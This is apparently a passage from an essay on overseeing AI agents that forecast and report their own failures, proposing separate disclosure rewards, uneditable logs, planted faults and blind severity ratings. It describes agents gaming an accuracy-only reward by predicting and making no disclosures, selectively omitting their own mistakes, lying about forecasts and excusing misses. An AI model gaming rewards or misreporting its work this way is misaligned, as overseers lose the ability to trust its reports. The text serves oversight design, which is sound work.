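If overseers reward only accurate forecasts, an agent can get a perfect score by predicting that it will disclose nothing and then disclosing nothing. The overseers would therefore have to reward disclosure separately, much as OpenAI keeps the reward for a confession separate from the reward for the work. They also need a record that the agent can't edit, and they could plant some faults themselves so that they know how many failures it should have found.

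To learn about the agent's operative values, the overseers would look at which failures it left out. Suppose 10 of the 20 failures exposed its own mistakes and 10 exposed faults in material that other people supplied. If it left out all 10 of its own and 2 of the others, chance is a poor explanation, because 12 failures picked at random would include all 10 of its own about once in 2,800 times. It might still have a good reason, such as its own mistakes being trivial. The overseers could test that by asking someone who doesn't know who made each mistake to rate how serious it is. The result would apply only to failures like those in the log, and the agent might behave differently where disclosure would have worse consequences for it.

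Once the meaning is fixed, the vague agent has to forecast disclosures in the overseers' sense, and can no longer say "Yes" by relying on a weaker sense. The uninformed agent may forecast 19 the first time, but should forecast about 8 once it has seen the log. The lying agent can still forecast 19, but the overseers will see that the forecast is wrong when they compare it with a record the agent couldn't alter. The self-excusing agent will probably forecast 19 both times and explain each miss. By the second batch, the overseers can stop relying on its forecasts without first deciding whether it believes its explanations.
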